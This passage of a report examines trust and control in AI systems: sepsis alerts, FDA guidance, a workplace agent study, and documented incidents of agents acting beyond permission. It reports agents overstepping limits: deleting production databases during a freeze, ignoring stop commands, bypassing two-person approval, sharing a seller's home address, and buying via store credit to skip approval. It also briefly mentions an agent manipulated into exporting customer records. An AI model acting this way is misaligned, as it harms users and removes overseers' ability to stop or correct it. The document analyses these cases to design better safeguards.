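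An alert can also be correct but useless if it only tells clinicians what they already suspect. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time by one measure, but only 53% of the time when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. It had apparently learned to recognise when clinicians already suspected sepsis. Staff had good reason to ignore such alerts, and counting false alarms would not reveal this problem.

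False alarms do much more damage if staff can't dismiss them. Suppose a nurse needs one minute to dismiss a false alert and 30 minutes to carry out the protocol. The table shows how much time she would waste on false alerts for every correct one. The second row uses the share of evaluated TREWS alerts that clinicians confirmed, which is only a rough measure of how many were correct.

| Share of alerts that are correct | She can dismiss alerts | She must follow the protocol |
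|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7 minutes | 220 minutes |
| 38% | 2 minutes | 49 minutes |

With these numbers, letting the nurse dismiss alerts saves more time than tripling their accuracy. Requiring her to comply turns a minor nuisance into hours of unnecessary work, some of it unpleasant or risky for patients. False alarms and missing overrides therefore overlap as explanations, because whether she can override an alert determines how much work and risk a false alarm creates.

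False alarms probably explain much of why staff ignored Epic's model, but they can't explain everything. Clinicians responded to nearly nine in ten TREWS alerts, even though they rejected or put off most of them. Hart's dispute would have ended quickly if he had been free to act on what he saw, regardless of the system's record.

There is good evidence that missing explanations cause confusion, but less evidence that they cause distrust. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes another sepsis system that gave no reasons for its alerts, and staff made up their own. One nurse believed that it searched records for keywords, which it did not. One doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The nurse was confused and the doctor encouraged overreliance, but neither showed distrust. The project's leaders changed their training and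 documentation after hearing from nurses.

TREWS and Epic's model differed in their training data, what they were designed to predict, and how much support hospitals gave their users, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. A better test would use the same model and alert threshold on every ward. Hospitals could randomly choose which wards get reasons with their alerts and which wards let nurses dismiss alerts, then measure trust, missed cases and unnecessary treatment separately.

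### The FDA's test for independent review

US law does not count some decision-support software as a medical device, which exempts it from device regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

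To meet this last condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is known about the particular patient and what isn't, such as missing test results. In one of FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it doesn't meet the condition because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors mattered most.

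FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a medical device, however good its explanations are, and so is a triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The experience with TREWS supports FDA's reasoning, since busy clinicians rarely studied the reasons on the screen. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes "time critical".

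The guidance also covers software that drafts documents. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis, if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. The rules do apply if the program analyses the image itself. FDA's lighter treatment depends on careful review, but a professional who has already approved forty drafts that day may not check the next one carefully.

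The test applies to the software and its intended use, so it doesn't give a nurse the right to disagree. A program could disclose everything FDA recommends, and a hospital could still require staff to follow it. Some nurses have sought protection through their contracts instead. *Nurses push back on healthcare tech*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that nurses at 17 HCA Healthcare hospitals ratified contracts with safeguards on AI. Their union says the contracts will give nurses a say in how hospitals introduce it. A say in choosing a system could prevent some bad alerts, but a nurse who faces one during a shift also needs permission to decline it. Hart's hospital later said that its AI tools were meant to support clinicians' judgment, not supersede it, but the charge nurse didn't apply that principle when he objected.

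## What has happened with AI agents in offices and on personal accounts?

Hospital alerts usually leave the action to a person, but an AI agent with access to a company's documents or someone's email can act first, and the people affected may find out later. Ordinary offices and phone users have only recently started using these agents, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, databases of reported failures and individual users' descriptions of what happened.

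### An agent in the team chat

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, an AI agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. The researchers all work for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Team Agent had its own account and could read and write in a team's chats, documents, code and bug reports. People could tag it to give it a job, but it could also act without being asked, for example by scheduling a meeting or reporting a bug in response to something it had read in the chat.

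The conversations between the teams and the agent had more than 41,000 turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They deliberately chose both fans and critics, and asked about times when the agent had helped or done damage. The interviews therefore provide good examples, but they can't show how many of the 11,000 responses were unwelcome.

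Many of the bad examples were things that nobody had asked for:

- The agent compared versions of documents, mistook revisions for contradictions, and left so many comments that developers lost part of a morning to them.
- It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened.
- It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs.
- When someone asked how a poster was going, it posted a link to the unfinished draft, which the author had not wanted anyone to see yet.

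The agent had the technical access to do all of this, but it lacked knowledge the team took for granted, such as that a vice president doesn't fix bugs and that a draft in a shared folder isn't ready for everyone to read. People rarely write such things down, so an agent can't look them up. It could have asked the poster's author, who could have said no in a second or two.

Team Agent also had successes. One participant said it had found a bug in a way that probably no human would have tried. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that had been lost in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it. The participant who described the morning of unwanted comments also called the agent a "lifesaver". Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent's freedom to act uninvited led to both its greatest successes and its worst failures, so a ban on uninvited actions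 would have prevented some of each.

People could also react in opposite ways to the same action. One participant was glad when the agent suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting. Another was annoyed when it made the same suggestion during a lively debate that was going well. The agent could count messages in both cases, but the count didn't show whether people wanted to stop. A third participant pointed out that a bad suggestion creates work, because somebody has to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them wanted it.

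### How people responded to Team Agent

Several participants could not work out what the agent had learned or what it would do next. One told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the participant did not know what had changed in its memory or whether the change would last. Users can't rely on an instruction to override an agent if they can't tell whether it worked.

The agent was great at debugging but got social norms wrong, and one participant remarked that the same person rarely shows both extremes. This unevenness made the agent harder to predict. First-time users of Operator and Manus had the same problem with those agents.

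In one team, a participant who asked for help in the chat also stopped getting it from colleagues, because they saw the agent reply and assumed that someone was dealing with the problem. Nobody distrusted the agent in this case. The harm came from the colleagues' belief that it was helping, which the participant knew was false.

One participant began to ignore the agent after learning early on "not to trust it", while another felt obliged to watch everything it did. The causal claim predicts both this disuse and this constant checking. Others who distrusted the agent kept using it but limited the damage it could do. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it low-stakes jobs inside the team's own chat, where people could correct its mistakes.

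A few people moved some conversations to private chats without the agent. Some wanted to discuss hiring, and one wanted to keep a sense of autonomy. Participants had several privacy concerns, including that an agent with one memory for many chats might repeat something from a small group in a channel of 1,500 people. Some also felt watched, especially after the agent sent private messages about people's tone. One participant felt the need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid such a message.

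People can feel this kind of distrust even when the agent makes no mistakes. An agent that always understood jokes could still make people careful about what they wrote. Moving to a private chat protects them but may also shut out colleagues, so the team can lose part of its conversation.

Whether people had chosen the agent also seemed to matter. A participant who felt it had been "thrust upon us" was hostile to its uninvited actions, while people who saw it as their team's own experiment forgave its early failures. This fits the idea that an agent's autonomy is poorly calibrated if it goes beyond what users agreed to. But the dislike could also have come first, since people who dislike an agent may remember its arrival as more of an imposition than it was.

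### A setting that a user didn't know about

One participant complained that the agent sent private messages, which the participant didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to. But the developers had made these messages opt-in. Everyone had signed a consent agreement before the agent joined their team, and each team could keep a list of people the agent could message privately.

The researchers did not establish what had gone wrong. An administrator may have set up the list without explaining it, or the participant may have agreed and forgotten. Either way, the participant was not aware of the setting as something they could use. A developer who checked only whether the product had an opt-in setting would have missed the problem.

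A nearly useless control was enough to win people over in the forecasting experiments, but here a much more useful one did not help someone who was unaware of it. Qadri and colleagues similarly found that people who felt they had no say were less tolerant of the agent's failures, regardless of what the software allowed.

The software lacked good controls for correcting some mistakes. When the agent made a series of edits to a shared document, people had no easy way to pick out its changes and reverse only those. Qadri and colleagues blame document editors and chat programs whose designers assumed that every user would be a person who could explain and undo their actions.

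The study has important limits. It covers one company, where employees were already keen to experiment with AI. Team Agent's developers co-wrote the paper and reviewed it before publication, although separate researchers ran the interviews and kept the raw interview data to themselves. Eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less. The study had no comparison group, such as similar teams with no agent or with one that acted only on request. One participant suspected that the team used its chat less after adding the agent, but nobody measured this.

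### What 695 reported failures have in common

Wang and colleagues classified incidents from a much wider range of products. On 17 June 2026, they copied two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They read the news reports behind each of the 950 records they found and kept the 695 in which a real system had failed in its dealings with people.

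They sorted these cases by kind of failure, of which there were 12, and by how much the system did on its own. In the 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part each time the system contributed something. Many of these involved chatbots that only produced text. In the 242 high-autonomy cases, the system took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved what it proposed or observed the result.

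Five of the 12 kinds concern what people could see, stop or undo. The percentages are shares of the low-autonomy and high-autonomy cases.

| Kind of failure | All cases | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility: people can't tell what the system is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
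| No timely intervention: they can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed intervention: they try to stop it or hand over to a person, but this doesn't work | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| No effective repair: they can't undo or put right what happened | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

One incident can involve several kinds of failure, so the rows overlap and adding them up would count some incidents more than once.

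The largest difference is in the third row. It follows partly from the definitions, since someone who takes part at every step normally has a chance to object before the next one. In 54 of the high-autonomy cases, people had too little time to act, and in 17 an attempt to regain control failed. A more reliable stop command could have helped in those 17 cases but would probably have come too late in most of the 54.

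The most common failure, with 261 cases, was the system going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. A stop button does little to prevent this. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He had only asked for information, so he had no reason to be ready to stop a purchase.

These figures are not failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the same systems completed without trouble. Journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a misplaced calendar entry. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so some of the differences may come from newer products or changes in what interested the press.

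The search also missed relevant cases. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records it had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in their collection. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 cases, or a quarter of all relevant cases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the list of categories is more reliable than the number of cases in each.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so giving an agent less freedom may change how a failure looks without preventing it. Wang and colleagues admit that their method makes this result more likely, because they developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases.

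### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent made by Replit and had declared an explicit freeze, telling it to make no changes. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent nevertheless ran destructive commands and deleted the production database, which holds a business's live data. It then reported that it had done this without permission and during the freeze.

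The founder noticed the problem only after the deletion was complete, too late to stop it. The agent had broken a freeze that was set beforehand. Wang and colleagues don't record whether the founder recovered the data, but the freeze itself provided no way to restore it.

A limit that a user types into a prompt, such as "make no changes", can fail because it only adds one more instruction to the text that the model takes into account, alongside the original task. The agent can still delete the database. Requiring a password that the agent doesn't have would prevent this, however the model interpreted its instructions.

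The agent accurately described what had happened but did not explain why. The founder could not tell from this admission whether the agent had overlooked the freeze, misunderstood it or treated something else as more important, and each would call for a different precaution.

At another company, PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, which left even less time to react. The agent, made by Cursor, had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. It used a digital key for the company's hosting service. Someone had created the key to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete live data.

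Nine seconds would be too short for even someone watching closely to step in. More importantly, nothing had shown people beforehand how much the key allowed. It was reasonable to let the agent work alone in a staging environment, where a mistake should do little harm, but the key made the possible harm enormous without anyone noticing.

The agent also removed the backups that should have made the deletion reversible. In another of the 695 cases, Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's stored files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. An undo button can restore only data that survives the action, so a developer has to prepare for it before the agent starts work.

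### A stop command that failed

Wang and colleagues report that in 2026 a director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. The director works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and OpenClaw is software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. She used her phone to tell the agent repeatedly to stop, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut the program down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

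She saw the problem in time to stop the agent, but the control within reach didn't work, and she had to get to her computer to use the one that did. Because of her profession, she presumably understood the risks better than most users, but that didn't help her stop the agent any sooner.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes what is apparently the same event differently. It names the director as Summer Yue and says the agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. In both accounts the agent deleted things against her wishes, but the accounts differ on what it deleted, so the details are less certain than the general problem.

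Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with other products. People could not reliably stop these systems through the channel they used to give them orders, and those who regained control usually did so through a second device, an administrator or other outside help. In an early case, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning while its owner was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and the music continued until the police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker.

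Someone who has seen a stop command fail has good reason not to trust the agent with any job she might need to interrupt, even if it seldom makes mistakes. If the agent got better at deleting the right emails, that would do little to restore her trust, because she would still doubt that she could stop the agent.

### "Allow always"

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, used a working control but misunderstood what it did. In late September 2026, he let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer (of $600, according to Mint) and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb learned of all this afterwards.

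Robb at first thought Muse had acted without permission. He later explained, according to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, that Muse had drafted a message with the pickup address and asked for permission to send it. He chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time", but still expected Muse to check with him before giving anyone the address. Muse sent the message to everyone who made an offer.

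According to Axios, Meta designed these permissions partly to avoid approval fatigue. Muse asks about more sensitive actions but can repeat lower-risk ones the user has already authorised without asking again. The user gets far fewer questions, but one careless answer can affect every later buyer.

With the earlier illustrative values and no undo button, "allow always" is the better choice only if the user would want at least 98.9% of the messages it covers. Robb couldn't judge that when he pressed "allow always" because he didn't know who would make an offer or for how much. He could easily have wanted to accept some offers and reject others.

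What he could see, stop and undo changed as the sale went on:

- Before the first message, he could see the address in the draft and could have limited his permission to one use.
- During the sale, he could probably have found out what was happening, since Meta says that Muse keeps a record of its actions. But he expected a question, so he had no reason to check the record.
- After the sale, he could apologise to the buyer, and the two made amends. He couldn't make anybody forget where he lived.

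Meta said that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but promised to make the permission request clearer. Its defence is correct in a narrow sense, because Robb had pressed the button. But he had agreed to less than the software recorded, and autonomy should fit what users have agreed to. The columnist Jason Aten made a similar point after finding that Muse had read his text messages. Meta replied that people have to opt in to this. Aten was sure he hadn't, but argued that even if he had clicked something by mistake, a design that surprises people in this way is bad.

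Robb's story is good evidence of confusion, since he predicted that Muse would ask again and was baffled when it didn't. The story is weaker evidence of distrust, because he had set out to test the product and compared himself to a guinea pig. The buyer may have had more reason for distrust, because software using Robb's name had told him that someone was at home when nobody was expecting him.

### Harmless actions and lost trust

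The clearest case of an agent losing a user's trust by acting without approval involved a harmless email. Instinct is a personal agent that people direct by text message. In August 2026, it sent the email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of an investment firm, without asking her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* describes the email as innocuous. Stanton said the action had broken her trust, and she disconnected the agent from her email.

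She did not object to the email's content, so an agent that wrote better emails would not have solved her problem. Her reaction also makes sense because an agent that sends a harmless email without asking could presumably send a harmful one the same way, and she had just learned that the agent did not need her approval. The company behind Instinct said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

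Disconnecting an account doesn't always stop an agent from using data it has already collected. The AI Incident Database describes another Instinct user, Vo, who had disconnected the agent from Google. The agent later acted on old emails because it had kept copies, though it apparently could no longer access new ones. Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* advises people who give up on an agent to wipe its memory as well as disconnect their accounts.

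According to the same article, Instinct uses a web browser that its user can't watch or take over, unlike Muse and OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots. This made the columnist nervous. Not being able to see what an agent is doing can make someone uneasy before it has done anything wrong, though this is only one person's reaction.

Approval steps can also fail when they cover some ways of taking an action but not others. In Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, Annica Benning says that her agent, Instinct, sends her a link to approve anything she buys with a credit card. After returning a swimsuit, she asked it to suggest alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She never approved it, but the agent paid with store credit, so the order went through and she couldn't cancel it.

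Benning had been relying on the agent for about a month and said it worked perfectly 90% of the time. When it made another mistake, booking a dinner for an evening when it knew she had other plans, it was able to cancel the booking and persuade the restaurant not to charge her.

Another user in the article, the chief executive Shane Mac, had two agents from SpaceXAI, one for his bank accounts and one for his company's Slack chat. He believed he had kept them apart until an employee told him that his bank balances had appeared in a team chat. The agent apologised for choosing the "wrong audience", which described the mistake but didn't explain it. It had probably confused two groups with similar names, a cause Mac could act on, for instance by renaming one of them.

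Mac, like the founder who used Replit, couldn't see the mistake as it happened. His employee noticed it first, and in several of the 695 cases the first people affected were also not the agent's user. In one, an agent trying out a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent received an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The service's customers had never dealt with the agent, so they could neither override it nor decide how far to trust it.

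### What incident records leave out

Many people are still using these products so far, which suggests that unapproved actions don't always destroy trust. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that people downloaded Muse more than ten million times in just over a month. Instinct says that about half of the people who sign up still use it at least once a week after the first month.

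These figures measure reliance, and people can rely on an agent while distrusting it a good deal. Someone may let an agent book restaurants but refuse it access to her email, just as Nest owners switched off one function and kept the rest. Most users may also never have had an agent act without their approval, or never have noticed it. The other half of Instinct's users no longer used it every week, but we can't tell from the company's figure whether they distrusted it, got bored or had nothing for it to do.

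Incident databases can't fill this gap, because their editors set out to record harm and controversy. None of the 12 kinds of failure is a loss of trust. A typical entry describes what the system did and who complained. It includes how someone felt only if that person told a journalist or posted about it, as Stanton did, so the databases miss people who quietly stopped using an agent or forgave it.

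The databases are incomplete even as records of lost control. Wang and colleagues point out that neither has a field for how much autonomy the system had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it needed approval, whether anyone could reverse the result or who was harmed. They had to infer the level of autonomy from news reports, which is one reason they used only two levels. An agent whose user approves a plan in advance and an agent whose user reads a summary afterwards both count as highly autonomous, although only the first user can say no before the agent acts.

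The companies that run these agents have records of when an agent acted without asking and whether its user withdrew a permission in the following week. If they compared these users with similar users whose agents had asked first, they could estimate how often an unapproved action leads people to use an agent less, including when the action was harmless. They would still have to ask people why they withdrew permissions.

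## How can designers and regulators prevent these failures?

Matt Robb could have limited what Muse sent to buyers, but only before it sent them his address. A control's value depends on when people can use it, so an agent needs controls that work before, during and after it acts.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known design guidance. Its 18 guidelines are grouped by when they apply: when someone starts using an AI system, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. They include making the system easy to dismiss and correct, making clear why it did what it did, and telling users when it changes. The researchers started with more than 150 existing recommendations, many of which overlapped, according to Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*. They then had 49 designers check the guidelines against 20 popular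 AI products. This tested whether the guidelines were relevant to real products, but not whether following them reduces confusion.

These guidelines predate today's AI agents, and an older idea suits agents better. Klein and colleagues argued in 2004 that automation can work as part of a team only if people can observe what it is doing, predict what it will do and direct it. In the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, the most direct gaps were in people's ability to observe and direct the system.

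Newer advice also comes from companies that build agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe Anthropic's guidance as relying on the user to give input at the start and on the agent to check back when it needs to. An agent that overestimates its chances of success, as many do, will check back too rarely. Mitchell and colleagues also criticise guidance from Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business for discussing people's roles but not how people behave during long sessions.

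### Before the agent acts

A limit is most reliable when the model has no way to break it. If the Replit agent's account had lacked permission to change the live database, the database software would have rejected the command to delete it.

Qadri and colleagues recommend giving agents their own permissions, separate from any person's. Amazon's Kiro agent instead had an engineer's permissions. A developer can start an agent with only the rights its task needs and have them expire when the task ends. But ending an agent's access doesn't delete what it has already copied. Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft Copilot could still return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

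Permissions can also limit how much data an agent can export. In another incident, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by making the request sound like routine administration, and the export required no approval. If the database had required a second person's approval to export more than 100 records, the wording of the request would have mattered much less.

None of these researchers tested permissions in an experiment. But the software itself enforces permissions, so they need less experimental support than a measure that depends on people paying attention. The main danger is that someone sets the permissions too broadly, as happened with the key at PocketOS.

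A preview shows people what an agent is about to do while they can still refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. A list of 40 new file names is easier to judge than 40 separate requests, because a bad name stands out among the others. Previews can also reveal queued instructions. In one incident, an attacker got into the control panel of a cryptocurrency trading agent and prompted it to move funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 was gone.

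Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" to high-stakes steps. They did not test this, and they cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A developer who judges previews by user satisfaction could therefore remove one that was catching errors.

### How long a record should an agent need?

Qadri and colleagues recommend progressive autonomy, which means starting an agent with tight limits and loosening them as it proves itself. Team Agent had a great deal of freedom from its first day, which one participant might have accepted more readily "if it's earned agency". The researchers drew the idea from their interviews and have not tested it.

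They also don't specify how long a good record has to be, but a calculation gives a minimum. With the earlier illustrative values, an agent should act without asking only if fewer than 10% of its actions are unwanted when people can undo them, or fewer than 1.1% when they can't. If the user doesn't want a share u of the actions of one kind that an agent proposes, the chance that the user wants n of them in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. The table shows how many wanted actions in a row it takes to bring that chance below 5%.

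| | With undo | Without undo |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable share of unwanted actions | 10% | 1.1% |
| Wanted actions in a row needed | 29 | 269 |

A user can therefore let an agent act on its own about nine times sooner if it has an undo button. This assumes that future tasks resemble past ones and that the user notices every unwanted proposal. If she notices only half, the agent needs a record about twice as long.

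An agent's good record of renaming files is little evidence that it will delete the right ones, so developers should expand its autonomy one kind of action at a time. After a major update to the model, they should probably start a new record.

### While the agent is working

People need to see what an agent is doing, what it will do next and whether it is waiting for them. A line such as "Moving file 12 of 40; next, old drafts" may be enough. Qadri and colleagues also recommend visible markers on an agent's actions in chats and documents. A marker reading "No person has taken this on yet" might have kept colleagues from leaving Team Agent to handle requests for help, though nobody has tested such a marker.

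A display can't make people look at it. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had regularly used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. An agent that requires someone's attention should therefore pause if the person doesn't give it, at least when pausing is safe.

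Typing "stop" in a chat sends the model another message to interpret. Separate software can stop an agent more reliably by cutting off its access to files and accounts, ending its program and canceling anything still waiting to run. This software should work from every device people use to instruct the agent, which would have let the Meta director stop her agent by phone.

Stopping an agent may also require halting work it has already passed on. An Australian telecoms company's software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not call back the technicians already on the road.

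Wang and colleagues argue that users need more options in between full delegation and shutdown. A user could pause an agent, or make it read-only so that it can answer questions about her files but not change them. She may use such a control sooner than an off switch, because she loses less if her suspicion about the agent is wrong.

### Can a person stop it in time?

A stop control prevents harm only if its user can notice the problem, decide what to do, reach the control and halt the agent before the effect becomes irreversible. If these steps take 5, 4, 3 and 1 seconds, the user needs 13 seconds to stop the agent. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in about nine seconds, so the stop would have come about four seconds too late.

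Delaying the deletion by 30 seconds would have left the user at least 17 seconds to spare, as long as the user learned of the pending deletion when the delay began. A better button would not have solved the problem, because noticing and deciding would have taken the full nine seconds even if the button had been under the user's finger and had worked instantly.

Developers can make a stop more useful by slowing down an agent's riskiest actions, because some harm builds up gradually. If an agent deletes 200 files at one per second, stopping it after 13 seconds saves about 187 of them. If it deletes one file every ten seconds, the same stop saves all but one or two.

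The time for noticing is the least certain of the four, because five seconds is realistic only if the user is near a screen. A 30-second delay won't help a user who is in a half-hour meeting. Being able to restore the files for several weeks would protect her better.

Experimenters can test a stop button by having each participant do other work while an agent edits a copy of their files. Without warning, the agent begins a harmful action that the experimenters planted. Software records when the action began, when the participant first reacted, when they pressed the button, and when the agent made its last change.

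The share of people who stop the action in time matters more than the average time they take, because an average can hide the slow ones. Suppose a system waits 30 seconds before acting, and nine people take 10 seconds to stop it while one takes 60. The average is 15 seconds, which looks safe, but one person in ten still loses her files.

Experimenters should repeat the stop test from a phone with a poor connection, and again after the agent has handed part of the job to another agent. They also need to check what condition the work is in after the agent stops. Halting halfway through moving a file could damage it, so the agent may need to finish moving that file before stopping.

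### After the action

Ordinary software should keep the agent's log, and each entry should include a short reason and a link to whatever the agent was responding to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log to find where they differ. Testers can also ask the agent to summarise a file they have deleted, then check whether it reports that it can't.

Undoing an agent's work is harder if people have kept working since. Suppose the agent rearranges a shared report at nine and a colleague corrects a figure at ten. Restoring the old version would erase her correction. Qadri and colleagues call for clean ways to reverse an agent's changes. In this case, that means keeping the colleague's edit and showing both versions wherever it conflicts with the restored text.

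Corrections also have to last as long as the user intends. An agent could adapt Yang and Newman's suggestion for the Nest by offering two choices, "Just this once" and "From now on", and showing the user any rule it saves. The Team Agent user who asked for fewer replies could then have checked what had changed.

The settings must also do what people expect. According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT addressed some users by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even though they had switched off memory and personalisation.

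### An agent that tidies shared files

Suppose the organiser asks an agent to tidy a project folder that she shares with her five colleagues. Even a simple request like this can go wrong. One user reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

Wang and colleagues report that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, recommends monitoring an agent's actions according to how much is at stake and how easily each action can be reversed. Designers can use the same principle to set a separate rule for each action the file agent might take.

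| Action | Possible harm | Can people reverse it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| List file names and dates | Very little | Nothing to reverse | Act freely within the folder |
| Rename or move a file | Colleagues can't find it, or links break | Yes, if the software keeps the old name and place | Show a preview at first; act alone after a good record |
| Edit a document | A wrong figure reaches a client | Only until someone uses it | Suggest the edit and let the document's owner accept it |
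| Remove an apparent duplicate | Someone loses the only copy of her work | Yes, for 30 days | Move it to a holding folder and tell its owner |
| Share a file outside the team | Outsiders read it | No | Ask the owner every time |
| Delete a file permanently | The work is gone | No | No permission; a person has to do it |

The agent first shows a preview of its plan to rename 40 files, move 25 and remove 12 as duplicates. It lists the duplicates first because wrongly removing a file would do the most harm. Two of them, "Budget final" and "Budget final 2", contain different figures. Ordinary software can compare their contents and take them off the list before anyone sees it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such automatic checks for anything that doesn't need human judgment.

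The organiser approves the renames all at once, but her approval doesn't cover her colleagues' files, so the agent asks each owner about their own duplicates. Colleagues also need a simple way to keep the agent out. Team Agent's users could stop it from reading a message, document or bug report by adding "#NoAgent". A similar label would protect a file here, but only if its owner knew about it, so the rules also have to be safe for people who don't.

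The moves start 30 seconds after approval, and a stop button appears in the folder, where all six people can use it. If anyone presses it, the agent finishes the file it is moving, loses permission to make changes and lists what it has done. Anything in the holding folder stays there for 30 days. That is too short for a colleague on six weeks' leave, so for her files the 30 days could start when she next opens the folder.

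Rules that apply to each action separately can miss the harm many actions cause together. Moving 300 files in one night could make a folder almost unusable, although each move is easy to reverse. Developers should also cap the number of changes the system can make per day, and let the team raise the cap if it gets in the way.

### Testing the controls before release

The earlier experiments on adjustable forecasts, advance explanations and limits on questions did not measure whether people could stop an agent from causing irreversible harm. Most of the guidance on permissions, previews, gradual autonomy and rollback is advice based on incidents and interviews.

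Wang and colleagues propose an evaluation that keeps the model and the task the same and varies only how the developer sets up the agent. They have not run one, but it could be done with the file agent. Experimenters would randomly assign each person one of three versions: a log only, a preview with a stop button, or a preview with a stop button and a confident written summary. The agent would plan the same 100 actions for everyone, 20 of them harmful, because a language model choosing its own actions might make different mistakes for different people.

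The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Log only | Preview and stop | Preview, stop and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped, out of 20 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| Good actions stopped, out of 80 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Share of actions that people expect to be good | 92% | 81% | 95% |
| Share of actions that are good | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Net benefit of the stops | 8 | 118 | 52 |

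The last row uses the earlier values, so stopping a harmful action saves 9 and stopping a good one loses 1. The version with the summary would probably do best in a survey about trust, but its users expect far too much of the agent and miss 14 harmful actions. Counting mistaken stops is just as necessary, because a user who stopped every action would catch all 20 harmful ones but get no help from the agent.

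Experimenters can measure people's mental models by pausing the agent and asking participants what it will do next. These tests should include unusual situations, as the cockpit experiment did. Experimenters can measure recovery by letting some harmful actions through and recording how many files participants restore correctly and how long it takes.

Experimenters who measure trust should ask about one kind of action at a time, for example, "How many of the next 20 duplicates will the agent identify correctly?" They can then compare the answers with the agent's actual performance. To see whether people are willing to depend on the agent, experimenters can also let them choose whether it works unattended and offer them a bonus that depends on the result.

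A small study could easily miss a real difference. If the preview raised the share of people who catch a particular error from 50% to 70%, experimenters would need about 90 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Some participants should be colleagues who share the folder but did not ask for the agent, since they may be harmed without having seen the preview.

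A single session also can't show whether people will still read previews after a month, when approval fatigue may have set in. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring how long people spend on reviews, how often they disagree with the agent and whether they look for more information when the stakes are higher. Shorter reviews could mean that people have become careless or skilled, so employers can't judge by review times alone. Staff who know they are monitored may also leave requests open longer to look thorough.

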